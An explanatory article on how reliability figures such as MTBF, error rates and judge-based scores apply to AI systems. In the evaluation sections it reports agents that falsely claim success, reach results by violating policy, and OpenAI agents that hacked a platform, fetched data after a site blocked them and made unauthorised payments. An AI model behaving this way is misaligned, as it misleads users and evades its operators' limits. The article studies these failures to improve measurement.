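# Reliability figures for AI systems: what failure rates, error rates and adversarial accuracy show about safety

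## What reliability figures measure

Reliability engineers estimate how often a product will stop working. Manufacturers of disk drives, aircraft and factory controls have long published these estimates as single numbers. Developers and vendors now describe AI systems similarly, using a mean time between failures, an error rate per task or an accuracy under attack. Each number depends on assumptions about how things fail. Engineers developed most of these assumptions for physical machines, and some do not hold for trained models.

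Electropedia is the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment. Its 2015 entry for *reliability* defines the term as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Time can be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance, as long as the unit is stated. A separate entry, for *reliability* as a measure, defines it as the probability of performing this way.

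### Faults, failures and five ways of counting

A fault is a defect that can cause failures when some input triggers it. A failure is an event in which the system does not deliver the required service. Suppose a programmer forgot about leap years when writing a calendar program. The fault is there from release but has no effect until 29 February, when the program fails and a user misses an appointment. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, which they define as a wrong internal state that can lead to a failure but may never reach the user. People who work on AI use "error" more loosely, and their "error rates" nearly always count wrong outputs, which are failures in this vocabulary.

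The common figures differ mainly in their denominators. Engineers call the denominator exposure, meaning the amount of use against which they count failures.

| Figure | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (hazard rate) | The chance of failing in the next unit of exposure, given no failure so far | Of 1,000 light bulbs still burning, one on average goes out in the next hour: 0.001 per hour |
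| Mean time between failures (MTBF) | The average operating time from one failure to the next | An office printer runs for 3,000 hours in a year and jams six times: 500 hours |
| Per-task error rate | The share of tasks of a stated kind on which the system fails | A phone app misreads the total on 3 of 100 receipts: 3% |
| Probability of failure on demand | The chance that a system fails when called on, averaged over the demands it meets in use | One smoke alarm in 100 stays silent when there is smoke: 1% |
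| Adversarial accuracy | The share of test cases a system still gets right when an attacker may alter the input within stated limits | A spam filter stops 98 of 100 junk messages as written, but only 60 once the senders may respell up to five words in each: 60% |

Adversarial accuracy differs from the other four figures, which describe how often something goes wrong in ordinary use. In an adversarial test, an opponent picks the inputs, and the result depends on what the rules allow the opponent to do.

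### The exponential model

Most statements about MTBF lean on one simple model. Assume that the failure rate is constant, and write it λ. Let R(t) be the probability that a unit is still working at time t. To be working a moment later, at t + Δt, the unit must have survived to t and then not failed in the short interval, which has probability 1 − λΔt. So

R(t + Δt) = R(t) × (1 − λΔt).

Subtract R(t) from both sides and divide by Δt, and the slope of the survival curve turns out to be −λR(t). The only function that starts at 1 and always falls in proportion to its own height is the exponential, R(t) = e^(−λt). The average lifetime is the area under that curve, 1/λ, and with a constant rate this is also the MTBF. Hence

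R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF).

When the failure rate is constant, the chance that a unit lasts as long as its mean time between failures (MTBF) is e⁻¹, or about 37%. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives an example in which the rate is 0.01 failures per hour and 63.2% of units have failed by 100 hours, which is the MTBF. Half of units fail by about 69% of the MTBF. A 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour job requires equipment with an MTBF of around 1,000 hours, a hundred times the length of the job.

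A constant rate also means that a unit that has run for years is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. NIST therefore recommends the model for the long flat middle of the "bathtub curve", after the early failures of new equipment and before wear sets in.

An MTBF of a million hours therefore describes a large population of drives while their failure rate is flat. Of 1,000 such drives in constant use, about nine will fail in a year. It does not mean that one drive will run for a million hours, or 114 years. MTBF is usually estimated by dividing the total time on test across all units by the number of failures, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015) explains for US defence equipment. If a thousand drives run for 1,000 hours each and one fails, the estimate is a million hours after six weeks of testing.

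Even that can be optimistic. Schroeder and Gibson's *Disk failures in the real world* uses replacement records for about 100,000 drives whose datasheets gave mean times to failure of 1 to 1.5 million hours. (Mean time to failure, or MTTF, is used for items that are not repaired; under the exponential model it equals the MTBF.) The datasheets implied that at most 0.88% would fail each year, but customers commonly replaced 2–4% a year, and up to 13% on some systems. Part of the gap arises because customers replace drives that the maker would call healthy, and one vendor found nothing wrong with 43% of returned disks. But reducing a replacement rate of 2–4% by 43% still leaves more than the datasheets implied. Replacement rates also rose steadily with age, with little sign of the flat part of the bathtub curve, and the times between replacements did not follow an exponential distribution.

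### Why software has a failure rate at all

Hardware fails when a part wears out, breaks or suffers an outside disturbance such as radiation. Engineers call these failures random because they affect individual units at unpredictable times. Software has no parts to wear out. Its faults are design faults, present in every copy from the start. The failures they cause are systematic, meaning the same trigger produces the same failure each time. Butler and Finelli concede in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software reliability is therefore meaningless in one sense, since a program is either correct or incorrect.

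Reliability is expressed as a probability even for a fixed program, because nobody can list in advance all the inputs it will receive. Some of those inputs trigger a fault, so failures occur at unpredictable times. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes the assessor's uncertainty about which inputs trigger failures from uncertainty about which inputs will occur in the future. A system's operational profile is the distribution of inputs and conditions it meets in actual use. Two people can run identical copies of a program and experience quite different reliability, because one of them often does the thing that triggers the fault.

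If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, the program handles n inputs without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If K inputs arrive per hour, then n = Kt after t hours, and for small p the probability is very nearly e^(−Kpt). This is the exponential curve again, with an MTBF of 1/(Kp). A controller that handles ten inputs a second and fails on one in a billion will run for an average of about 28,000 hours between failures, or a little over three years. The calculation assumes that p stays constant and that the inputs are independent, but neither is guaranteed. Troublesome inputs often come in runs, as when bad weather degrades a sensor's readings for an hour.

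Counting faults is therefore a poor way to judge reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

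### Where MTBF fits AI, and where it stops fitting

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is well suited to the computers that train AI models. A large training job runs on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) in lockstep, and if one component stops, the whole job usually stops. The failure rates of the parts then add up, so N identical parts have one Nth of the MTBF of a single part. *MCCL* (2026) reports an estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop within half an hour even if each network link had a mean time to failure of five years. Five years is 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 gives about 26 minutes.

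Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed eleven months of records from two clusters at Meta. On the larger one they counted 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, or about one per server every 154 days. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs, which occupies 2,048 servers, would have about 13 failures a day, a projected mean time to failure of 1.8 hours. They report that such projections closely matched what happened to real jobs on 4 to 512 servers.

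Engineers can plan with numbers like these. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) put the interval between failures with 100,000 GPUs at 18 minutes. Because a restart could take up to 10 minutes, only 44% of the time would go into training, so Meta redesigned the recovery procedure.

The failure rate varies over time and between clusters, though. On the larger of Kokolis and colleagues' clusters, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year. For the 16,384-GPU job, those rates correspond to nearly five hours and 40 minutes between failures, respectively. The other cluster had the same design but a lower rate of 2.34, possibly because its users ran lighter workloads. New equipment can also be troublesome. *SIGMA* (2025) reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day on a cluster of just over 1,600 accelerators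 during its first phase of use. Reliability also differs between individual servers. In Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 63-server cluster, three servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators kept a machine out of a job, though some of these exclusions were precautionary. The National Research Council's guide makes the general point that no system has a single true MTBF, because the figure depends on the conditions and the particular units.

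Still, the parts of this hardware break more or less separately, a stopped job is usually hard to miss, and a technician can replace a broken part with a sound one. The trained model's faults, however, are in its learned weights, which are the same in every copy, so loading a fresh copy doesn't fix them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities underestimates the chance that they all fail. The closest thing to a repair is to retrain the model or change the rules around it, but that produces a different system, to which the old record may no longer apply.

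Hours are also a poor unit for a model, because it can fail only when someone is using it. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of tasks. The MTBF is two hours for an office that sends it 50 tasks an hour and twenty hours for one that sends five, although both use the same model. If the second office then takes on a harder kind of work, its MTBF changes again without any change to the model. Language models also generate text partly at random, so they can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. Zhao therefore defines a language model's reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks, drawn from a given operational profile, without a failure.

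### How low the targets go

In aviation, which has the best-known target, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. According to Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, a failure condition is "extremely improbable" if its average probability per flight hour is of the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, "extremely remote" between that and 10⁻⁷, "remote" between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, and "probable" above that. In the United States, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives non-binding guidance on showing that an aircraft's systems comply, and also uses averages per flight hour.

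The one-in-a-billion figure is based partly on airliner accident rates from the 1970s. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports that airliners worldwide had roughly four accidents per million hours, and that people in the industry attributed about a tenth of them to aircraft systems. The aim became to reduce the rate of accidents caused by aircraft systems from four per ten million hours to fewer than one. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the next step, which was to assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each kill. Dividing 10⁻⁷ per hour among them gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The figure is therefore a limit for one failure condition, and it depends on a round-number guess at how many there are. It is also far too small for anyone to confirm by flying aircraft and waiting for failures.

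Outside aviation, the usual reference is IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical process when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SIL) on two scales, one for functions needed at most once a year and one for functions needed more often or continuously. The summary page *IEC 61508:2010* lists both scales.

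| Level | Rare demands: probability of dangerous failure on demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

According to the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 4 on the left-hand scale means at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year. If a function must act once a year and fails one time in 10,000, it fails dangerously about once in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ times per hour.

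A model does not reach SIL 2 by scoring 99.5% on an AI benchmark. The table covers dangerous failures of a defined safety function on the demands it meets in service, while a benchmark counts wrong answers of every kind on questions that somebody chose. The standard's concept of safety integrity is also broader than a failure count. An IEC (2022) presentation describes it as covering systematic failures, including those in software, as well as random hardware failures.

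### Reliability, safety and security

The word "dangerous" in that table marks the difference between reliability and safety, which people often confuse. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can have either without the other. A table saw with no blade guard may start reliably for twenty years and still be dangerous to its owner. Similarly, a chatbot that is required to answer chemistry questions correctly may do so every time, even for a customer who wants to poison someone. Its error rate is zero, and no improvement in its reliability would make it safer.

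An automatic train brake that stops the train for false alarms several times a day is unreliable, but it is fairly safe because a train standing at a protected signal hurts nobody. Its safety depends on the surroundings, since an aircraft engine that shut itself down as often would be dangerous.

A reliability figure from ordinary use can be badly misleading about security, which concerns deliberate and unauthorised acts. An attacker who knows which input triggers a fault may be able to trigger it immediately, even if random use would do so only once in 5,000 years. The low failure rate applies to inputs drawn from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in ordinary use, and the attacker does not draw inputs from it.

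Safety and reliability can also conflict within a single figure. Suppose a medical model sorts 100 cases, getting 70 right and one wrong, and refers the other 29 to a doctor because it cannot classify them. Pan and colleagues would count a justified referral as successful and reliable, which gives a failure rate of 1%. A hospital that bought the model to clear its backlog might count all 29 referrals as failures and report a rate of 30%.

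## Deciding what counts as a failure and detecting it

A language model's refusal to answer, like the medical model's referrals, may or may not count as a failure. Zhao describes research by Zhou and colleagues that sorted the answers of several model families into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Models adapted to follow instructions were right more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers more often. Suppose an old model gets 50 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 10 wrong, while its successor gets 65 right, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. The failure rate falls from 50% to 35% if avoidance counts as failure, but triples from 10% to 30% if only wrong answers count. The rate of wrong answers is probably more useful for students, who can look a fact up if they get no answer, but for an ambulance dispatcher waiting for an address, no answer may be as bad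 as a wrong one.

Assessors also have to identify the ways a task can end and decide which of them count as failures. In Zhao's example of a model that handles billing disputes, a conversation may end with an adequate answer, a handover to a person, the customer giving up, or a turn limit. Unless the assessors agree beforehand which endings are failures, two of them can read the same transcripts and report different failure rates.

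### False success and forbidden shortcuts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating software. τ-bench, a widely used test of agents, has them handle customer service for an airline or a shop. Another model plays the customer, and a program scores each run, largely by comparing the final state of the company's database with the expected one. This catches many failures that a reader of the conversation would miss, because agents often report work they have not done.

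Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs on the test's successor, tau2-bench. In the airline and retail tasks, a little under half of the failures ended with a message claiming success, such as confirmation of a refund that wasn't in the database. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. That suggests independent checking helps, although the telecom tasks differ in other ways. On AppWorld, a test built around email, shopping and payment apps, when coding agents failed and reported an outcome, they claimed success 76% of the time.

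A per-task error rate counts a system that admits it failed a task the same as one that falsely reports success. But a customer who is told that a refund failed can call the airline, while one who is wrongly told it succeeded may not find out for weeks.

An agent can also reach the right result by breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success". They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and checked whether each successful run had also followed the shop's or airline's policy, reported data accurately and respected the customer's wishes. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. GPT-5 succeeded on 79% of retail tasks by the benchmark's own scoring. If 27% of those successes were corrupt, the low end of the range, GPT-5 would have completed 58% of the tasks without a violation.

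The effect is larger when an agent has to succeed every time. The share of tasks on which all four runs succeeded, known as pass^4, ranged from 18% to 58% before the extra checks and from 2% to 24% after them. The checks are strict, since a single misstated policy disqualifies a run, just as a skipped identity check does. GPT-5 did most of the judging, including of its own runs, though the researchers analysed 131 cases by hand.

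### Severity

A single failure rate treats a misspelt name and a deleted database as equal. The usual remedy is to grade failures by severity and calculate

risk = P(violation) × expected severity of a violation.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a study of 15 models. It weights low-severity violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and high ones at 1.0, and counts only the worst violation in each task. The safety score is one minus the risk.

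Severity weights can give two agents the same safety score even when one does far more damage. Suppose agent A commits a low-severity violation, weighted 0.25, in 4% of tasks, and agent B commits a high-severity violation, weighted 1.0, in 1% of tasks. Both have a risk of 0.01 (0.04 × 0.25 and 0.01 × 1.0) and a safety score of 0.99. If each of A's violations costs $10 to fix and each of B's costs $1 million, then over 1,000 tasks A's 40 violations cost $400 and B's ten cost $10 million. Under these weights, a high-severity violation counts as only four times as bad as a low-severity one, but in this example it costs 100,000 times as much.

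Averaging safety with other qualities hides even more. An agent might score 0.80 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability, 0.90 for robustness and 0.99 for safety, where the missing 0.01 is a 1% chance of catastrophe on each task. Eliminating the catastrophes would raise its average from 0.8725 to 0.875, a difference most readers would ignore. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in it as a separate constraint.

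Engineers often consider a third factor, how easily someone would notice the failure. Bednarczyk (2026) and 13 co-authors adapted an established engineering method (failure mode, effects and criticality analysis) to patient summaries written by language models. The method grades each kind of failure by occurrence, severity and detectability. By that standard, it is worse for an agent to falsely report success than to admit failure, even when the immediate damage is the same.

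A medical AI system's failure rate can vary considerably with which errors are counted and how serious they must be. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, a study summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. About 1.47% of the sentences contained a hallucination, meaning clinically relevant content with no basis in the source. Of these, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment, or about 0.65% of all sentences. The omission rate was 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate. A vendor that advertises only a hallucination rate leaves out omissions, although a summary that fails to mention a penicillin allergy can be as dangerous as one that invents a diagnosis.

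Missing details were also the main concern in a hospital pilot described in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Of 100 AI-drafted discharge summaries with detailed safety feedback, 88 had no potential for harm, one was likely to cause moderate harm, and none was likely to cause severe harm. But 100 summaries are far too few to reveal a severe error that occurs once in thousands.

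### When the detector is wrong

Once assessors have defined failure, they need an oracle to decide whether one occurred. The oracle may be a physician, a program or another language model, and it can miss real failures or flag acceptable outputs. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs it flags.

Let p be the true failure rate and take N outputs. Of these, pN are failures, and the oracle flags pN × sensitivity of them. The other (1 − p)N are acceptable, and it flags (1 − p)N × false-alarm rate of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

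observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for success rates and concludes that the raw score is biased unless the judge is perfect. The exception is the one failure rate at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With this judge, a model that never fails has an observed failure rate of 10%, and one that always fails has a rate of 70%. The errors cancel at a true failure rate of 25%. Models that fail less often than that look worse than they are, and models that fail more often look better.

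When failures are rare, false alarms and missed failures distort the measured rate very differently. Suppose human reviewers never raise a false alarm but miss 90% of severe errors. The rate they report will be a tenth of the true rate, so if one summary in 1,000 contains a severe error, they will report one in 10,000. Reviewing more summaries would make that figure more precise but would not correct the understatement.

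Suppose a vendor wants to confirm a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 using an automatic judge that catches every failure and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 acceptable outputs. In a million outputs, the judge would flag the ten real failures and about 1,000 acceptable outputs. If there were no failures, it would still flag about 1,000, and chance alone moves a count of that size by about 32 either way. The vendor therefore can't tell from the number of flags whether there were ten failures or none, so the judge can't confirm the rate by itself.

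One solution is to correct the observed rate. Rearranging the formula gives

p = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates both error rates from a calibration set that people have labelled, then calculates a corrected rate with a confidence interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a small set of expert labels with a much larger set of cheap, noisy ones. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) moves the pass mark instead. If the requirement is a true failure rate below 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the observed rate must be below 0.05 + (0.80 − 0.05) × 0.02, or 6.5%. (A proper test would also allow for uncertainty in all these estimates.)

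This works well when failures are common. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a random calibration set of 10,000 outputs would contain 0.1 failures on average, so there would usually be none from which to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Testers can plant errors and see how many the judge catches, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The false-alarm rate is also hard to estimate. For the judge above, experts would have to label about ten million acceptable outputs to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect they were looking for.

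Experts can recheck only the outputs that the judge flags, about 1,010 per million in this example, which is much cheaper and removes the false alarms. This doesn't catch the failures that the judge missed, because experts never see them.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models as judges because experts are slow and expensive. Zhao lists several known biases in these judges, which may favour an answer because of its position, its greater length, or its resemblance to their own writing.

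*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures the first of these on LLMBar, a test in which a judge chooses the better of two responses. When the two responses swapped places, the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time, and stronger MiniMax models did so 12–15% of the time. A flipped verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders, so even the stronger judges were wrong in at least 6–7% of their verdicts. More accurate judges flipped less often across the eight models tested, but that result comes from a single dataset.

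Taking a majority vote helps less when judges tend to make the same mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the errors in juries of Qwen3 judges had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 on LLMBar, and those in juries of MiniMax judges 0.66 to 0.71. At a correlation of 0.95, five judges provide about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Agreement among judges also does not prove that they are right because, as Zhao points out, it cannot reveal a bias that they all share.

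Advani's results are worse and bear more directly on failures that users do not notice. Five judge models read agents' runs on tau2-bench and estimated whether the agent had completed the task. Advani used AUROC to measure how well their scores separated false successes from real ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1.0. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. On AppWorld, where the judges' scores had to separate false successes from honest failures, the best score was 0.54.

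The tau2-bench judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. Runs that contained wording such as "successfully" got completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, regardless of the outcome. Removing the closing message, or all of the agent's words, did not solve the problem. Simple statistical classifiers did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, although they were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark. The five judges were models from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may well do better, but anyone relying on them would still need to measure their error rates on the kind of failure in question.

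### Errors in the answer key

Checking the database avoids the problem of tone, but someone still has to write down what the database should contain. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks for their main results, and compared them with results on the full set.

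Measured accuracy rose substantially on the clean tasks. So did calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, which improved more noticeably than the other aspects of reliability. Safety scores also improved for almost all agents, while consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Faulty answer keys can make calibration look worse than it is. For example, an agent that is 90% confident about each of 50 tasks and solves 45 is perfectly calibrated, but if a faulty answer key marks ten of those 45 as failures, its score drops to 70% and it appears overconfident by 20 percentage points.

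In the formula, a wrong key that rejects good work is a source of false alarms. If it does so on 5% of tasks, even a flawless agent will have a measured failure rate of 5%. A wrong key can also accept bad work. Cao and colleagues found runs that τ-bench scored as successes only because of quirks in the simulated customer's behaviour.

### The Pieces Technologies case

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and care. In an August press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that the software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. The chief executive said the company was on track for a rate of less than one in a million. Healthcare Dive reports that the company's later advertising gave separate rates for "critical" and "severe" hallucinations, both below 1 in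 100,000, a limit 100 times lower than the one in the press release.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company on 18 September 2024. According to his office's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), his investigation found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the products. The press release did not include a corrected rate, and Paxton's office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated.

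Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention product safety. It also said no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity, so it had spent several years developing its own. That may be a fair defence against the charge of deception, but it also means the company itself decided which errors were severe enough to count.

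The settlement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance" with no financial penalty. If Pieces advertises accuracy figures, it must disclose how it defines and calculates them. It must also tell current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products, inform its directors and employees of the settlement, and submit to compliance monitoring. The settlement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to have it withdrawn after one. Smarter Technologies has since acquired the company, as SmarterDx (2025) announced.

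By 10 September 2024, Pieces Technologies (2024) had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the advertised rate applied to all of them, they would contain at most about 54 severe hallucinations. At the 2023 limit of 0.1%, there could be 5,400.

A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system selected summaries at random, a second AI flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed the flagged ones. The physician could therefore remove false alarms but would not see anything the second AI had missed. The measured rate is thus at most the true rate multiplied by that AI's sensitivity, which the spokesperson's description did not include. If the AI caught one severe hallucination in ten, a measured rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 540 among the 5.4 million summaries rather than 54. Physicians could look for the missing ones by reading a random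 sample of the summaries the AI had passed, but they would have to read about 11,000, on average, to find one.

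## The unit, the conditions of use and the version

The 1.47% hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues found in AI-written clinical notes is a rate per sentence, but a doctor relies on whole notes. If each note had 30 sentences and hallucinations occurred independently, 36% of notes would contain at least one. Hallucinations probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower that share, but it would most likely still be well above 1.47%.

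A vendor can make a failure rate look smaller by choosing a smaller unit. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses contain an error, and errors occur independently.

| Unit of exposure | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| One response | 1% |
| A conversation of eight responses | 7.7% |
| One user's week, with 20 such conversations | 80% |

The unit should match the job. Zhao points out that a single prompt and response may suit a service that only sorts messages into categories, but resolving a billing dispute can take several turns. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest counting hours spent on tasks or tool calls (commands an agent sends to other software).

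### From decisions to hours

If a system makes K decisions an hour and each fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure within t hours is

P(failure by t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

Even with an error rate of one in a million per decision, a system that makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, would have an MTBF of only about 28 hours. It would have a 25% chance of failing during an eight-hour shift and a 58% chance of failing within a day. If every wrong decision were catastrophic, meeting aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would require an error rate of one in 36 trillion decisions.

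At ten decisions a second, errors are unlikely to be independent. If a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in one image, it will probably fail on the next too, because the two are nearly identical. Suppose errors come in runs of 50. The same one-in-a-million error rate then produces one run about every 1,400 hours, instead of a single error every 28 hours. Each failure is worse, though, because missing a pedestrian in one image may have no effect, while missing them for five seconds can be fatal. For such a system, the number of runs per hour and their length are more useful than the error rate per image.

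### Incident lists are not rates

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It then began publishing reports of other cases in which its models acted without authorisation. There were 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site blocked its request. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

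We can't calculate a rate from the list of 19 cases without knowing the number of agent runs. Nineteen cases in 10 million runs would be about two per million, while 19 in 10 billion would be about two per billion.

The 19 reports aren't a count of failures either. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). It is therefore unlikely to report further examples of a familiar failure. A single report can also cover many events, and one describes 27 occasions on which a model inserted unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) instead counts the organisations that OpenAI had notified by 26 September about misaligned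 activity by its agents. OpenAI warned that its reports were not comprehensive and did not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard OpenAI looks for them. The four cases it added in October all happened in June, but it learned of three only in August or September. It has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic, so it may find more cases even if its agents misbehave less often.

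Comparing models by their incident counts is no more reliable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 13 incidents from the system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model) for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and one from the card for Opus 4.6. The compilers included every incident they found that a public document described in enough detail, so a developer that writes fuller reports will appear to have more incidents. The counts therefore don't show that Mythos Preview misbehaves 13 times as often as Opus 4.6.

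Incident reports show that a kind of failure can happen, and often how it happens. Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes but decline to calculate rates from them. California's records of driverless-car tests are more useful for calculating rates because they include the miles driven.

### The operational profile

Even with a suitable unit, a failure rate is an average over a particular mix of tasks. Zhao writes the probability of failure on demand as a sum over the operational profile:

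probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) × F(x).

P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in actual use. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that input and 0 if it doesn't. For language models, whose answers vary from run to run, F(x) is the probability that the model fails on x. Nobody can list every possible input, so assessors usually group inputs into kinds of task.

Suppose a school secretary and a paralegal use the same model for three kinds of task.

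| Task | Model's failure rate | Share of secretary's tasks | Share of paralegal's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising emails | 0.5% | 90% | 30% |
| Copying figures from tables | 4% | 9% | 20% |
| Finding relevant court decisions | 20% | 1% | 50% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **1.0%** | **11%** |

The secretary has an 82% chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure, and the paralegal has a 10% chance. If the developer halves the failure rate on court decisions, the paralegal's overall rate falls to 6%, but the secretary's falls only from 1.0% to 0.9%.

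The mix of tasks also affects averages of real test scores. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on two sets of reading questions and then varied the assumed share of each set. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice questions at high-school level. The weighted average of its two scores is 87% if RACE-H makes up 10% of the work, and 59% if RACE-H makes up 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%, so its average falls only from 89% to 85%. GPT-4o has a higher average than Claude only if RACE-H makes up less than about 3% of the work.

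The 55.2% is suspect, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same test and the paper's description of its own plots ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini there. But the effect of the weights does not depend on whether that score is right. The profiles are also invented. The researchers based their default mix on the sizes of the two datasets, and they warn that such a stand-in is not suitable for real deployments.

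The real profile is difficult to determine. Zhao notes that a company can learn from its records how often common requests occur, but can learn little about rare ones. Privacy rules also limit what the company may examine, and users who send feedback may not be typical. When the shares are uncertain, a range reflects what is known better than a single figure does. If an assessor knows only that RACE-H questions make up between 10% and 90% of the work, GPT-4o's failure rate is between 13% and 41%.

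### Looking for faults and estimating their frequency

About a third of the IBM software faults in Adams's study each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years, because the inputs that triggered them hardly ever occur. According to *Software Metrics Programs*, fewer than 2% of the faults had a mean time to failure of under five years, and these caused the frequent failures.

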